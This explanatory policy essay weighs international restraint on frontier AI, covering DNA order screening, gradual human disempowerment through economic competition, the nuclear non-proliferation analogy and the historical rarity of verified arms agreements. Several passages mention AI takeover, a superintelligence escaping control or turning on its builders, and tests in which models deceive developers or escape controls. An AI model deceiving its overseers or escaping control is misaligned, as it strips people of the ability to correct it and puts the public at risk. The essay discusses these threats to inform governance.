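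Rules on inference could require cloud providers to identify customers who rent many chips and to look for signs of attacks. Those signs would be hard to detect in biology. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, mostly for tasks such as reading papers, writing and coding. A provider that blocked every worrying word would block a lot of ordinary science. Reading everyone's requests would also invade privacy much more than counting chips, and would still miss anyone running a model at home.

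Screening DNA orders avoids most of these problems. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous, and many already do voluntarily. A legal requirement would have to cover suppliers in nearly every country, as well as machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, or buyers would go wherever the checks were weakest. Screening wouldn't stop every biological attack, but it works no matter which model the attacker used, and governments could require it without waiting for an agreement on AI.

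## Gradual disempowerment through economic competition

Gradual disempowerment depends on how much people let AI do, and a restraint regime limits only what AI is capable of doing. A country could stop all frontier development and still spend twenty years replacing its clerks, police and judges with existing models. How many of them it could replace would depend on how good those models were.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

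Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they can't function without them.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

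Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they may refuse if he mistreats too many of their relatives. A government that taxes AI companies and automates its police has much less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from a resource such as oil and tends to be less answerable to its people.

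Culture is the least obvious case. In the past, beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with those people. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume most of what circulates, harmful ideas could keep spreading despite the damage they do. AI can already imitate some human work convincingly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a study in which American adults could identify images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to chance.

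Competition is enough to cause this outcome, even if nobody wants it. A company that has people check every decision is slower than one that doesn't. AI workers can be copied in minutes, and employers don't owe them a minimum wage. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

Suppose companies run by AI start with 5% of the economy and grow 10% a year, while companies run by people grow 3% a year. The AI-run companies would have 42% of the economy after 40 years and 73% after 60, even if no company ever changed how it is run.

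Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If people who lose their jobs live on government payments, the government gains power over them just as it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a rich society that people no longer control. In a worse outcome, AI outbids people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

### Why aligning each AI with its owner doesn't stop it

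If every AI does exactly what its owner wants, a company's AI raises profits, a ministry's AI makes the ministry efficient, and a party's AI helps the party win elections. None of them has the job of keeping ordinary people influential, and an owner who gave an AI that job might lose out to competitors who didn't.

Some alignment researchers reply that aligned superintelligence could solve this problem too. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit answers that the smartest AI will probably belong to a large company or a government. By the time that AI exists, the institution may have relied on weaker AI for years, and the new AI will be aligned with whatever the institution has become.

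If members ended a pause as soon as researchers solved alignment, they would remove the main obstacle to replacing people with AI. An exit condition based only on the risk of AI takeover could therefore end the pause too early.

### Criticisms and replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the argument convincing only if AI is misaligned or if power ends up with a small group of people. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if it does, governments can tax those wages. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power, since they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

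This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control. But it is much less reassuring for people who don't run a country or an AI company, because a world in which a few owners keep all the influence would still permanently disempower very many people.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that owning everything would protect even the elite. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he points out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings lost much of their power to other people, through civil war and revolution. The aristocrats also lacked the superhuman investment advisers that Davidson expects owners to have.

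Others rely on politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of legal company for AI agents, argues that governments could redistribute the gains, and that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for when legal rights would be enough to protect people:

D + C > S

Here D is how much AI depends on humans, C is what a conflict would cost the AI, and S is the share of resources that humans need. Once AI no longer needs people, D is zero and only the cost of conflict protects them. The argument assumes that AI wants what humans have and would break the law to get it, which supports Davidson's view that misalignment accounts for most of the risk. But the same reasoning applies if a few human owners take the place of the AI, because they too would have less reason to respect other people's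 rights once they no longer needed those people.

Kulveit calls the political reply a "shell game" in which people say the state will fix the economy, then that democratic culture will restrain the state, and then that some economic or political measure will protect culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems weaken for the same reason. He is right that they could fail together, though he doesn't show that they must. Institutions that start out strong might also keep each other strong.

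The last criticism is that people would notice and fight back. Davidson thinks the problem is slow enough for society to deal with as it emerges. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. He expects organised opposition and serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming.

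Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process may weaken the usual ways of correcting it. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a protest is less threatening to a government with automated police. People can still fight back, but only while somebody needs their work. A limit on AI's capability would give them more time to do so.

### A ceiling on capability and a limit on adoption

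MIRI's draft treaty would put a ceiling on the capability of the models anyone may build, but it deliberately does not restrict most existing uses of AI. How much this would help prevent gradual disempowerment depends on how the ceiling compares with the level at which AI can replace most workers.

If the ceiling is well below that level, AI takes over parts of many jobs but employers still need people. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate automation with a simple model in which wages first rise and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Nobody knows at what level of AI capability wages would peak, but a ceiling that stopped AI while wages were still rising would block most of this route to catastrophe, and workers might earn more than they do now.

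If the ceiling is near the replacement level, slightly cheaper computing or slightly better software around an old model could make replacing millions of people worthwhile, even if no one trains a forbidden model.

A ceiling on AI capabilities does little to prevent gradual disempowerment if it is above the level at which AI can replace most workers. Companies and governments would already have the AI they needed to do so, and only a limit on adoption would stop them. The ceiling would still keep AI from becoming even harder for people to understand, which might help them notice that they were losing power.

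### Which case would a freeze today be?

Evidence from workplaces suggests that a freeze in December 2026 would leave AI below the replacement level for the economy as a whole, but near it for some office jobs.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise calendars. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

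An eight-hour day has room for twelve 40-minute tasks. If the model has an independent 72.6% chance of succeeding at each one, it completes all twelve about 2% of the time. Human employees make mistakes too, but an employer couldn't let this model handle customer records unsupervised.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in November, when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. The models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index, and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI is a research organization, so its standard may be higher than an average office's.

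AI can eliminate jobs without doing everything an employee does. If it does three quarters of the work in an office, the employer needs only a quarter of the staff for the same output. Whether the others lose their jobs depends on how much more work there is to do. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found employees moving into supervisory roles. This is consistent with companies still needing people now, but it is little evidence of how many supervisors they will need later.

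None of these tests covers the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. If those models are as powerful as employees told Axios, a treaty that let the companies sell them could set the limit on AI capability near the level needed to replace workers in much more office work. Software that can only use a computer would still be unable to do most physical jobs.

### How falling costs raise the pressure under a fixed ceiling

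A model that is too expensive to replace anyone today may be cheap enough in a few years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

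The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Under a freeze there would be no new levels, so the slower rate is probably a better guide. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect measure of what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

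The table shows how long it would take AI to become cheaper than a person at a task it can already do. The last column uses a hypothetical rate for a regime that also restricts research and chips.

| Cost of AI today, compared with a person | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 4.7-fold a year | Falling 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 11 months | 18 months | 5.7 years |
| 100 times as much | 1.8 years | 3 years | 11 years |
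| 1,000 times as much | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 17 years |

MIRI's draft would slow the fall in AI prices by restricting research and chips, and its training limits would stop companies from developing many of the new models that do old tasks at a lower price. But prices could still drop as companies competed for customers and factories made more of the existing chips. Restricting only large training runs would clearly protect less against this route than restricting research and hardware as well.

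### Could governments limit adoption as well?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They conclude that the rules need international coordination, which a restraint regime also needs.

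Governments that could agree on rules for developing frontier AI might still fail to agree on rules for adopting AI. Development rules mainly affect a few companies with enormous data centres, whereas adoption rules affect nearly every employer. An inspector enforcing an adoption rule can check that a person signed off on a loan refusal, but not that the person thought about it. Armies would be especially reluctant to keep people in jobs that a rival had automated.

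Rules on AI adoption don't have to work perfectly. A single accounting firm that secretly replaces its staff with AI is not a catastrophe in the way that a single secret superintelligence could be. Governments could therefore rely on ordinary tools such as licences, labour laws and taxes, and put tariffs on goods from countries without similar rules.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It compares a future AI economy to oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it wrongly says most citizens live in abject poverty. Both countries have shared a lot of oil money with their citizens but given them little political power. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Both examples are good reasons to settle the rules early.

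A restraint regime would make such a tax easier to collect, because inspectors would already have a register of large computing clusters. It would also make the tax more effective by slowing the fall in AI prices. If AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, a 50% tax would make it undercut a worker about two months later than it otherwise would, compared with a year later if it gets only 1.5 times cheaper each year.

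A tax does not keep governments accountable, though. The economist Roger Myerson thinks AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines political institutions, and his *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends strengthening the local foundations of those institutions. He adds that the countries that adopt AI first need to be the most cautious.

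### Dependence on AI and opposition from workers

The longer people rely on AI, the harder it becomes to take away. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled and that, at most, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Once hospitals and tax offices depend on those agents, few governments will want to switch off a data centre, even if its owner has obstructed an inspector.

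Dependence is a smaller problem for a rule that forbids only stronger models, since nobody would lose anything they already have. But companies that profit from AI would have more money to lobby against the rule, and customers would expect steady improvements to continue.

*Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) argues that job losses could instead create the political support for a lasting ban. Mass unemployment is harder for a company to dismiss than an AI accident, which it can call a glitch. Unions already know how to organise, and small businesses that expect to fail might join them.

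But the job losses have to be fast. If they are slow, Sterri and Skjelbred expect governments to buy off the opposition with small concessions, and workers to blame themselves for not learning new skills. This is awkward for Jedlička and Davidson, because it suggests people may be least likely to resist when the change is gradual.

Sterri and Skjelbred even suggest supporting faster automation for now, to provoke a backlash. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that rapid unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and make an international ban harder to negotiate. Campaigners can respond to job losses without supporting faster automation, which also seems self-defeating because workers would have little reason to trust a movement that had helped put them out of work.

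A backlash may also come too late if AI becomes dangerous before it is widely used. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need revenue, so they have to release products along the way. This argument has become less convincing since Anthropic and OpenAI staff began debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use.

Sterri and Skjelbred reject banning only deployment, because laboratories would keep building better models, the temptation to use them would grow, and their eventual release would put many people out of work at once. A limit on adoption therefore would not last without a ceiling on capability. Unless that ceiling is low enough that employers still need most people, a limit on adoption is necessary too.

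A ceiling that low would prevent the job losses that might have built support for it. But workers who expected to lose their jobs if it were lifted would have a personal reason to defend it, even if they never worried about AI takeover. They might keep defending it after researchers had solved alignment. Sterri and Skjelbred fear that these workers could even turn against alignment research, because its success would bring back the AI that threatens their jobs.

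## How AI compares with nuclear weapons as an object of agreement

AI is harder to control than nuclear technology in some ways and easier in others. Supporters of an international regime for AI often cite nuclear weapons, which governments have limited with some success since the 1960s. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as an example to follow. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on the same scale. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports both views and argues that the comparison is a mistake.

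### The nuclear bargain

The main bottleneck in building a nuclear weapon is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. The plants that make it can also make fuel for power stations, so a government can get most of the way to a bomb under cover of a civilian energy programme.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, sets out the bargain that governments agreed in 1968. Five states may keep their nuclear weapons. States without them promise not to acquire any and let the IAEA check their nuclear material, and in return they keep an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

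*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspections work. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit every month, every three months or every year, depending on the material, and leave cameras behind. They try to detect the loss of any "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of what one bomb requires, such as 8 kg of plutonium. They don't have to open every container, because if a state has taken material from 5% of them, checking 45 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one with material missing.

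Nuclear inspections have worked well at declared sites. As of 2023, no state was known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from one, and none had acquired a nuclear weapon while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But seven members had pursued nuclear weapons, and inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

Iraq nearly built a bomb in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and the world found out only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in the states that accept it. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even when it no longer had a programme to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

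The Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in North Korea even though the inspections worked. The inspectors' first visits showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but years of diplomacy achieved little, and North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

Of the four countries, only South Africa gave up finished weapons, but inspections didn't make it do so. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), it joined the treaty in July 1991 and revealed in March 1993 that it had built and destroyed six nuclear devices. The Belfer Center notes that South Africa's first declaration to inspectors didn't mention the weapons programme. The IAEA later compared the highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared with what its pilot plant could have produced, and found the amounts consistent. Inspectors can therefore confirm that a country has disarmed if that country wants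 to prove it.

Inspectors can quickly lose track of a nuclear program, as they did in Iran. Under the Additional Protocol, they had found uranium particles at three undeclared sites. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors haven't returned to the bombed sites since, and that nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium. Iran had declared another enrichment plant the day before the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

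Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A similar problem could arise under MIRI's draft treaty, which allows strikes on data centres as a last resort. A strike might destroy the buildings and also end the inspections that would show what survived.

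### Why some technologies are easier to control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that states' ability to limit a weapon depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses of the technology from civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

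They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles from 1970. Best prospects for agreement (2 cases) | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Agreements with limited inspections or none (16 cases) |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope (6 cases) | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements (5 cases) |

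Long-range missiles became easier to control. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections to tell the two apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. The two countries could then agree on limits without inspections.

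Agreements on weapons in space became harder to reach as satellite technology developed. In 1967, when few satellites existed and outsiders could tell what they were for, governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Later, the same spacecraft could repair a satellite or wreck it, and armies and companies came to depend on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

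Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone", the bottom-right corner of the table, because military AI looks like civilian AI and will soon be part of almost everything a state wants to keep secret. They suggest limiting what states do with AI rather than what AI they have. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage is done, which would be no use against an AI takeover.

The study's conclusion is weaker evidence against a cap on training than it sounds, because the study assesses military uses of AI, whereas a cap applies to military and civilian models alike. Its 24 technologies also exclude components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't test an agreement to limit chips.

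Inspections could still expose a country's secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A cluster is big and visible, but it may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces all at once. Inspectors checking its training runs could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

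Daley considers a modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. Even this could get stuck in a loop where fear of spying leads each side to restrict what inspectors see, which leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents at home use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse, because a future model might extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when inspectors collected it.

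Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

### Where AI is harder to control

Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen material leaves a shortfall. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium, the remaining stock no longer matches the records. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original untouched, so checking the stock wouldn't reveal the theft. Unlike stolen plutonium, each copy can also be used to make more. The IAEA could calculate how much uranium South Africa might have made, but inspectors can't calculate how many copies of a model might exist.

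AI is also worth more to the economy. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. More importantly, countries can have nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons, so the nuclear treaty lets them keep most of what they want. With AI, the most useful model may also be the most dangerous one. MIRI's draft similarly lets people keep existing AI, but companies would have to give up the better products they expected to sell next.

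The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required the least of the strongest countries, since it let the United States, the Soviet Union and three others keep their nuclear weapons. An AI prohibition would require the United States and China to give up the most, so they would be harder to persuade than weaker states.

The role of private companies is less new. The IAEA already inspects many privately owned nuclear plants, and when other countries worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear powers offered to have their own commercial plants inspected too. But private companies didn't lead the development of nuclear weapons, and they couldn't increase their profits by distributing the weapons widely, as AI developers often can with their systems.

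An AI limit would go out of date much faster than a nuclear one. Critics say a bomb needs as little as an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity. That is a serious error, but it doesn't grow much from year to year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a compute limit would be off by the same factor of eight in less than two years.

It is also unclear where an agreement on AI should set the limit. As AI Frontiers notes, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one transforms its position. AI, by contrast, becomes more useful gradually. Superintelligence might be a sharp threshold, but nobody can say which training run would cross it.

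Finally, AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Everyone who negotiated over nuclear weapons had seen what they do to a city, and it still took 23 years after Hiroshima to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments gave inspectors much stronger powers only after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon. A disaster caused by misuse of AI might similarly push governments to act, but an AI takeover might leave nobody in a position to negotiate.

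### Where AI is easier to control

AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input as easy to control as enriched uranium, because people smuggle chips, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues instead that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs that few countries can produce at scale. Baker adds that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium.

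Baker and the *Bulletin* are right about the present. Uranium ore is fairly common, and North Korea enriched it despite poverty and sanctions but can't make advanced AI chips. AI Frontiers has a better case about the long run, because a nuclear bomb will always need fissile material, while a given AI capability needs fewer chips every year.

Hidden chips also wear out, whereas Iran's missing uranium will still be usable in a bomb in fifty years. Inspectors could count chips much as they count containers of nuclear material. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were missing, checking 230 at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of noticing.

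Large data centres are easier to find than enrichment plants, which can be small enough to hide in a tunnel. But small clusters of chips leave no trace like the uranium particles that revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear sites. Unlike uranium, chips might eventually keep a record of what they have been used for.

AI's biggest advantage over nuclear weapons as an object of agreement is political, because governments that see the danger of misaligned superintelligence have a stronger selfish reason to comply than they ever had under the nuclear treaty. A state that secretly builds a bomb usually expects to be safer for it, but secretly building a misaligned superintelligence may make the state its first victim.

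The world has lived with North Korea's bomb for two decades because other countries can deter its use, but nobody knows how to deter a superintelligence that has escaped control. An AI treaty might therefore have to be more effective than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not prevent North Korea from leaving and building a bomb.

### What specialists conclude

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI inspections. He considered the objections that might be raised to them and asked whether states had overcome similar objections to nuclear inspections. For example, companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. They may also worry about inspectors seeing secret technology, but American and Russian inspectors have counted each other's warheads under soft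 covers that hid the design. Baker estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems would be no worse than the ones nuclear negotiators solved, if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments first set up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. He did most of this work as a contractor for OpenAI, but his argument rests on history that anyone can check.

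Baker's analysis applies only to very large training runs in data centres, and it assumes that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to evade the rules. MIRI's limit of 16 chips goes far beyond that scope. Nuclear inspections also expanded slowly, from research reactors in the early years to secret facilities in the 1990s, and AI may not allow that much time. Baker mostly considers the obstacles one at a time, whereas Daley's loop suggests that fixing one can make another worse.

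Other writers reject the comparison more firmly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap, arguing that the real contest is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. But inspectors can count chips and factories. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, while experts have no accepted way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to treaties that depend on safety tests, but a much weaker one to limits on hardware.

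AI Frontiers argues instead for copying bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technology already in wide use. Such standards could make ordinary AI products safer, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### What policy could and couldn't change

Governments could make permitted and forbidden computing easier to tell apart. Missiles became distinguishable from space rockets because of where and how the superpowers deployed them. Governments could similarly require large training runs to be done in dedicated data centres, away from military and commercial work, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

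They could also start testing inspection methods before they agree on a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests. These methods later became part of the test-ban treaty's verification system. He thinks AI would need a much faster version of this process, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. A simple register of the largest clusters would give inspectors some of the experience and legal authority that Baker considers essential.

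Policy has less influence over how deeply AI becomes embedded in the economy. Governments can slow this slightly, but the history of satellites suggests that it is better to reach an agreement early. The concentration of chipmaking is also temporary, and export controls may shorten that period by giving China more reason to build its own industry.

Policy cannot make software as hard to copy as plutonium is to produce, or give AI a natural threshold at which it becomes dangerous. Nobody can responsibly cause a disaster to convince people who doubt the risk.

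The United States never had to convince the Soviet Union that nuclear weapons worked. For an agreement on AI, it would have to convince many of its own officials, and then China, that a superintelligence might turn on whoever built it. Governments could share evidence of this danger, such as tests in which models deceive their developers or escape their controls.

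## How often strong technology agreements have been reached and kept

Nuclear weapons are only one precedent. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that more than 250,000 international treaties exist. Governments therefore agree often, but they have hardly ever agreed to ban a technology that they all wanted. The base rate, meaning how often governments have reached agreements in the past, depends on which agreements you count.

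### Which agreements to count

Most treaties cover subjects like taxes, extradition and air travel, where governments gain little by cheating. These treaties show that states can negotiate, but they are weak evidence that states would keep an agreement when they could gain a lot by breaking it.

Arms control, in which potential enemies agree to limit their weapons or how they use them, is a closer match. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, identifies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. That is about 0.7 agreements a year worldwide. But the count is broad, including demilitarised zones and the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany.

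Few of Vaynman's 225 agreements would meet all four criteria for strong coordination, which are binding duties, coverage of every capable actor, verification and enforcement. Baker counts just over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. In the rest of arms control since the Second World War, he finds only two major agreements with such requirements, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed. Together, these make about fifteen agreements, which would be about 7% of Vaynman's total, although her count starts more than two centuries before his.

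The class that best fits a prohibition on frontier AI is even smaller. It consists of bans on something that at least some of the strongest states want, applied equally to all of those states. A cap on nuclear warheads lets each side keep thousands, whereas a ban on superintelligence would allow neither the United States nor China to have it.

### Why rivals refuse inspections

Two rivals could keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and both save money, yet Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as "exceedingly rare". The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of everything it produced. Coe and Vaynman measure spending rather than counting agreements, and find that the arms races in their three case studies account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases therefore matter a great deal, but they don't show how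 often negotiations succeed.

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating does not by itself explain why states fail to reach arms agreements. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, which would cost far less than an arms race. But the inspectors would also learn other secrets, such as how to attack the base they are checking.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. A deal has to satisfy two conditions. The first is that the watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, this means:

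[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to build the new weapon succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the deal saves the two sides compared with an arms race or a war, G is what the cheater would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret project has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, a deal requires the rival to have at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required chance of detection nearly triples to 63%. This is a bad sign for AI, because better algorithms could speed up a secret project every year, raising its chance of success in each period.

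The second condition limits how open a state can safely be. If inspections would reveal so much that the watching state would do better by attacking or building more weapons, the other state won't let inspectors in. A deal is possible only if the least openness that would deter cheating is still safe for the state being watched. Without this condition, rivals in the model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

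Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their clearest failure. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors couldn't investigate the weapons without learning how he was protected. They also needed to see the palaces where he slept, which were big enough to hide weapons work. He had reason to fear being overthrown, since the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams, but American officials mistook Iraq's obstruction for evidence of weapons programmes.

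Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see an enormous hull that took years to build. Attempts to limit armies and air forces failed. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors. Britain didn't want inspectors to discover how small its stocks of war material were, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

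The United States and the Soviet Union were able to reach their first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, in 1972 once they could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to watch, so the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two countries settled on narrower inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. At one factory, a sensor checked whether each missile that left was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

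These cases, which Coe and Vaynman chose for their variety, show convincingly that the trade-off shaped what rivals would accept. The INF Treaty is the most hopeful precedent for AI, because negotiators eased the trade-off by redesigning the inspections. Coe and Vaynman also expect agreements to come more easily between open societies, which is less hopeful for AI. American companies announce many of their data centres, whereas China would have to reveal more to give the United States the same confidence.

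### When rivals do agree

Vaynman argues in a book that political upheaval makes agreements more likely. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If the rival then gets a new leader or faces mass protests, the government may become unsure, and a deal with thorough inspections may be worth the risk. Vaynman calls this "risking". In "hedging", two states that used to trust each other become less sure of each other and write down what they had left informal, usually with only light monitoring.

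One view is that an AI agreement could arrive at an unpromising moment, as the INF Treaty did, so it would help to have inspection plans ready. Before that treaty, American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders were serious, while Soviet advisers noticed that Reagan was losing popularity over a scandal about arms sales to Iran. But upheaval can also destroy agreements, as political changes in Japan and Germany ended the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. An AI halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of leader.

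Some specialists think rivals can't make worthwhile agreements. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants stability while China and Russia want to overturn the existing order. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an AI agreement and then cheat. They put the chance that any treaty would really limit frontier work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They give no count to support this estimate, and they say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section it comes from.

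Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, disagree with both pessimists and optimists about arms control. They point out that rivals have signed agreements during tense periods as well as calm ones, and that cheating often doesn't end an agreement. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States stayed in the treaty and later negotiated new ones. They also warn that a shared interest isn't enough for an agreement if neither side can accept the inspections.

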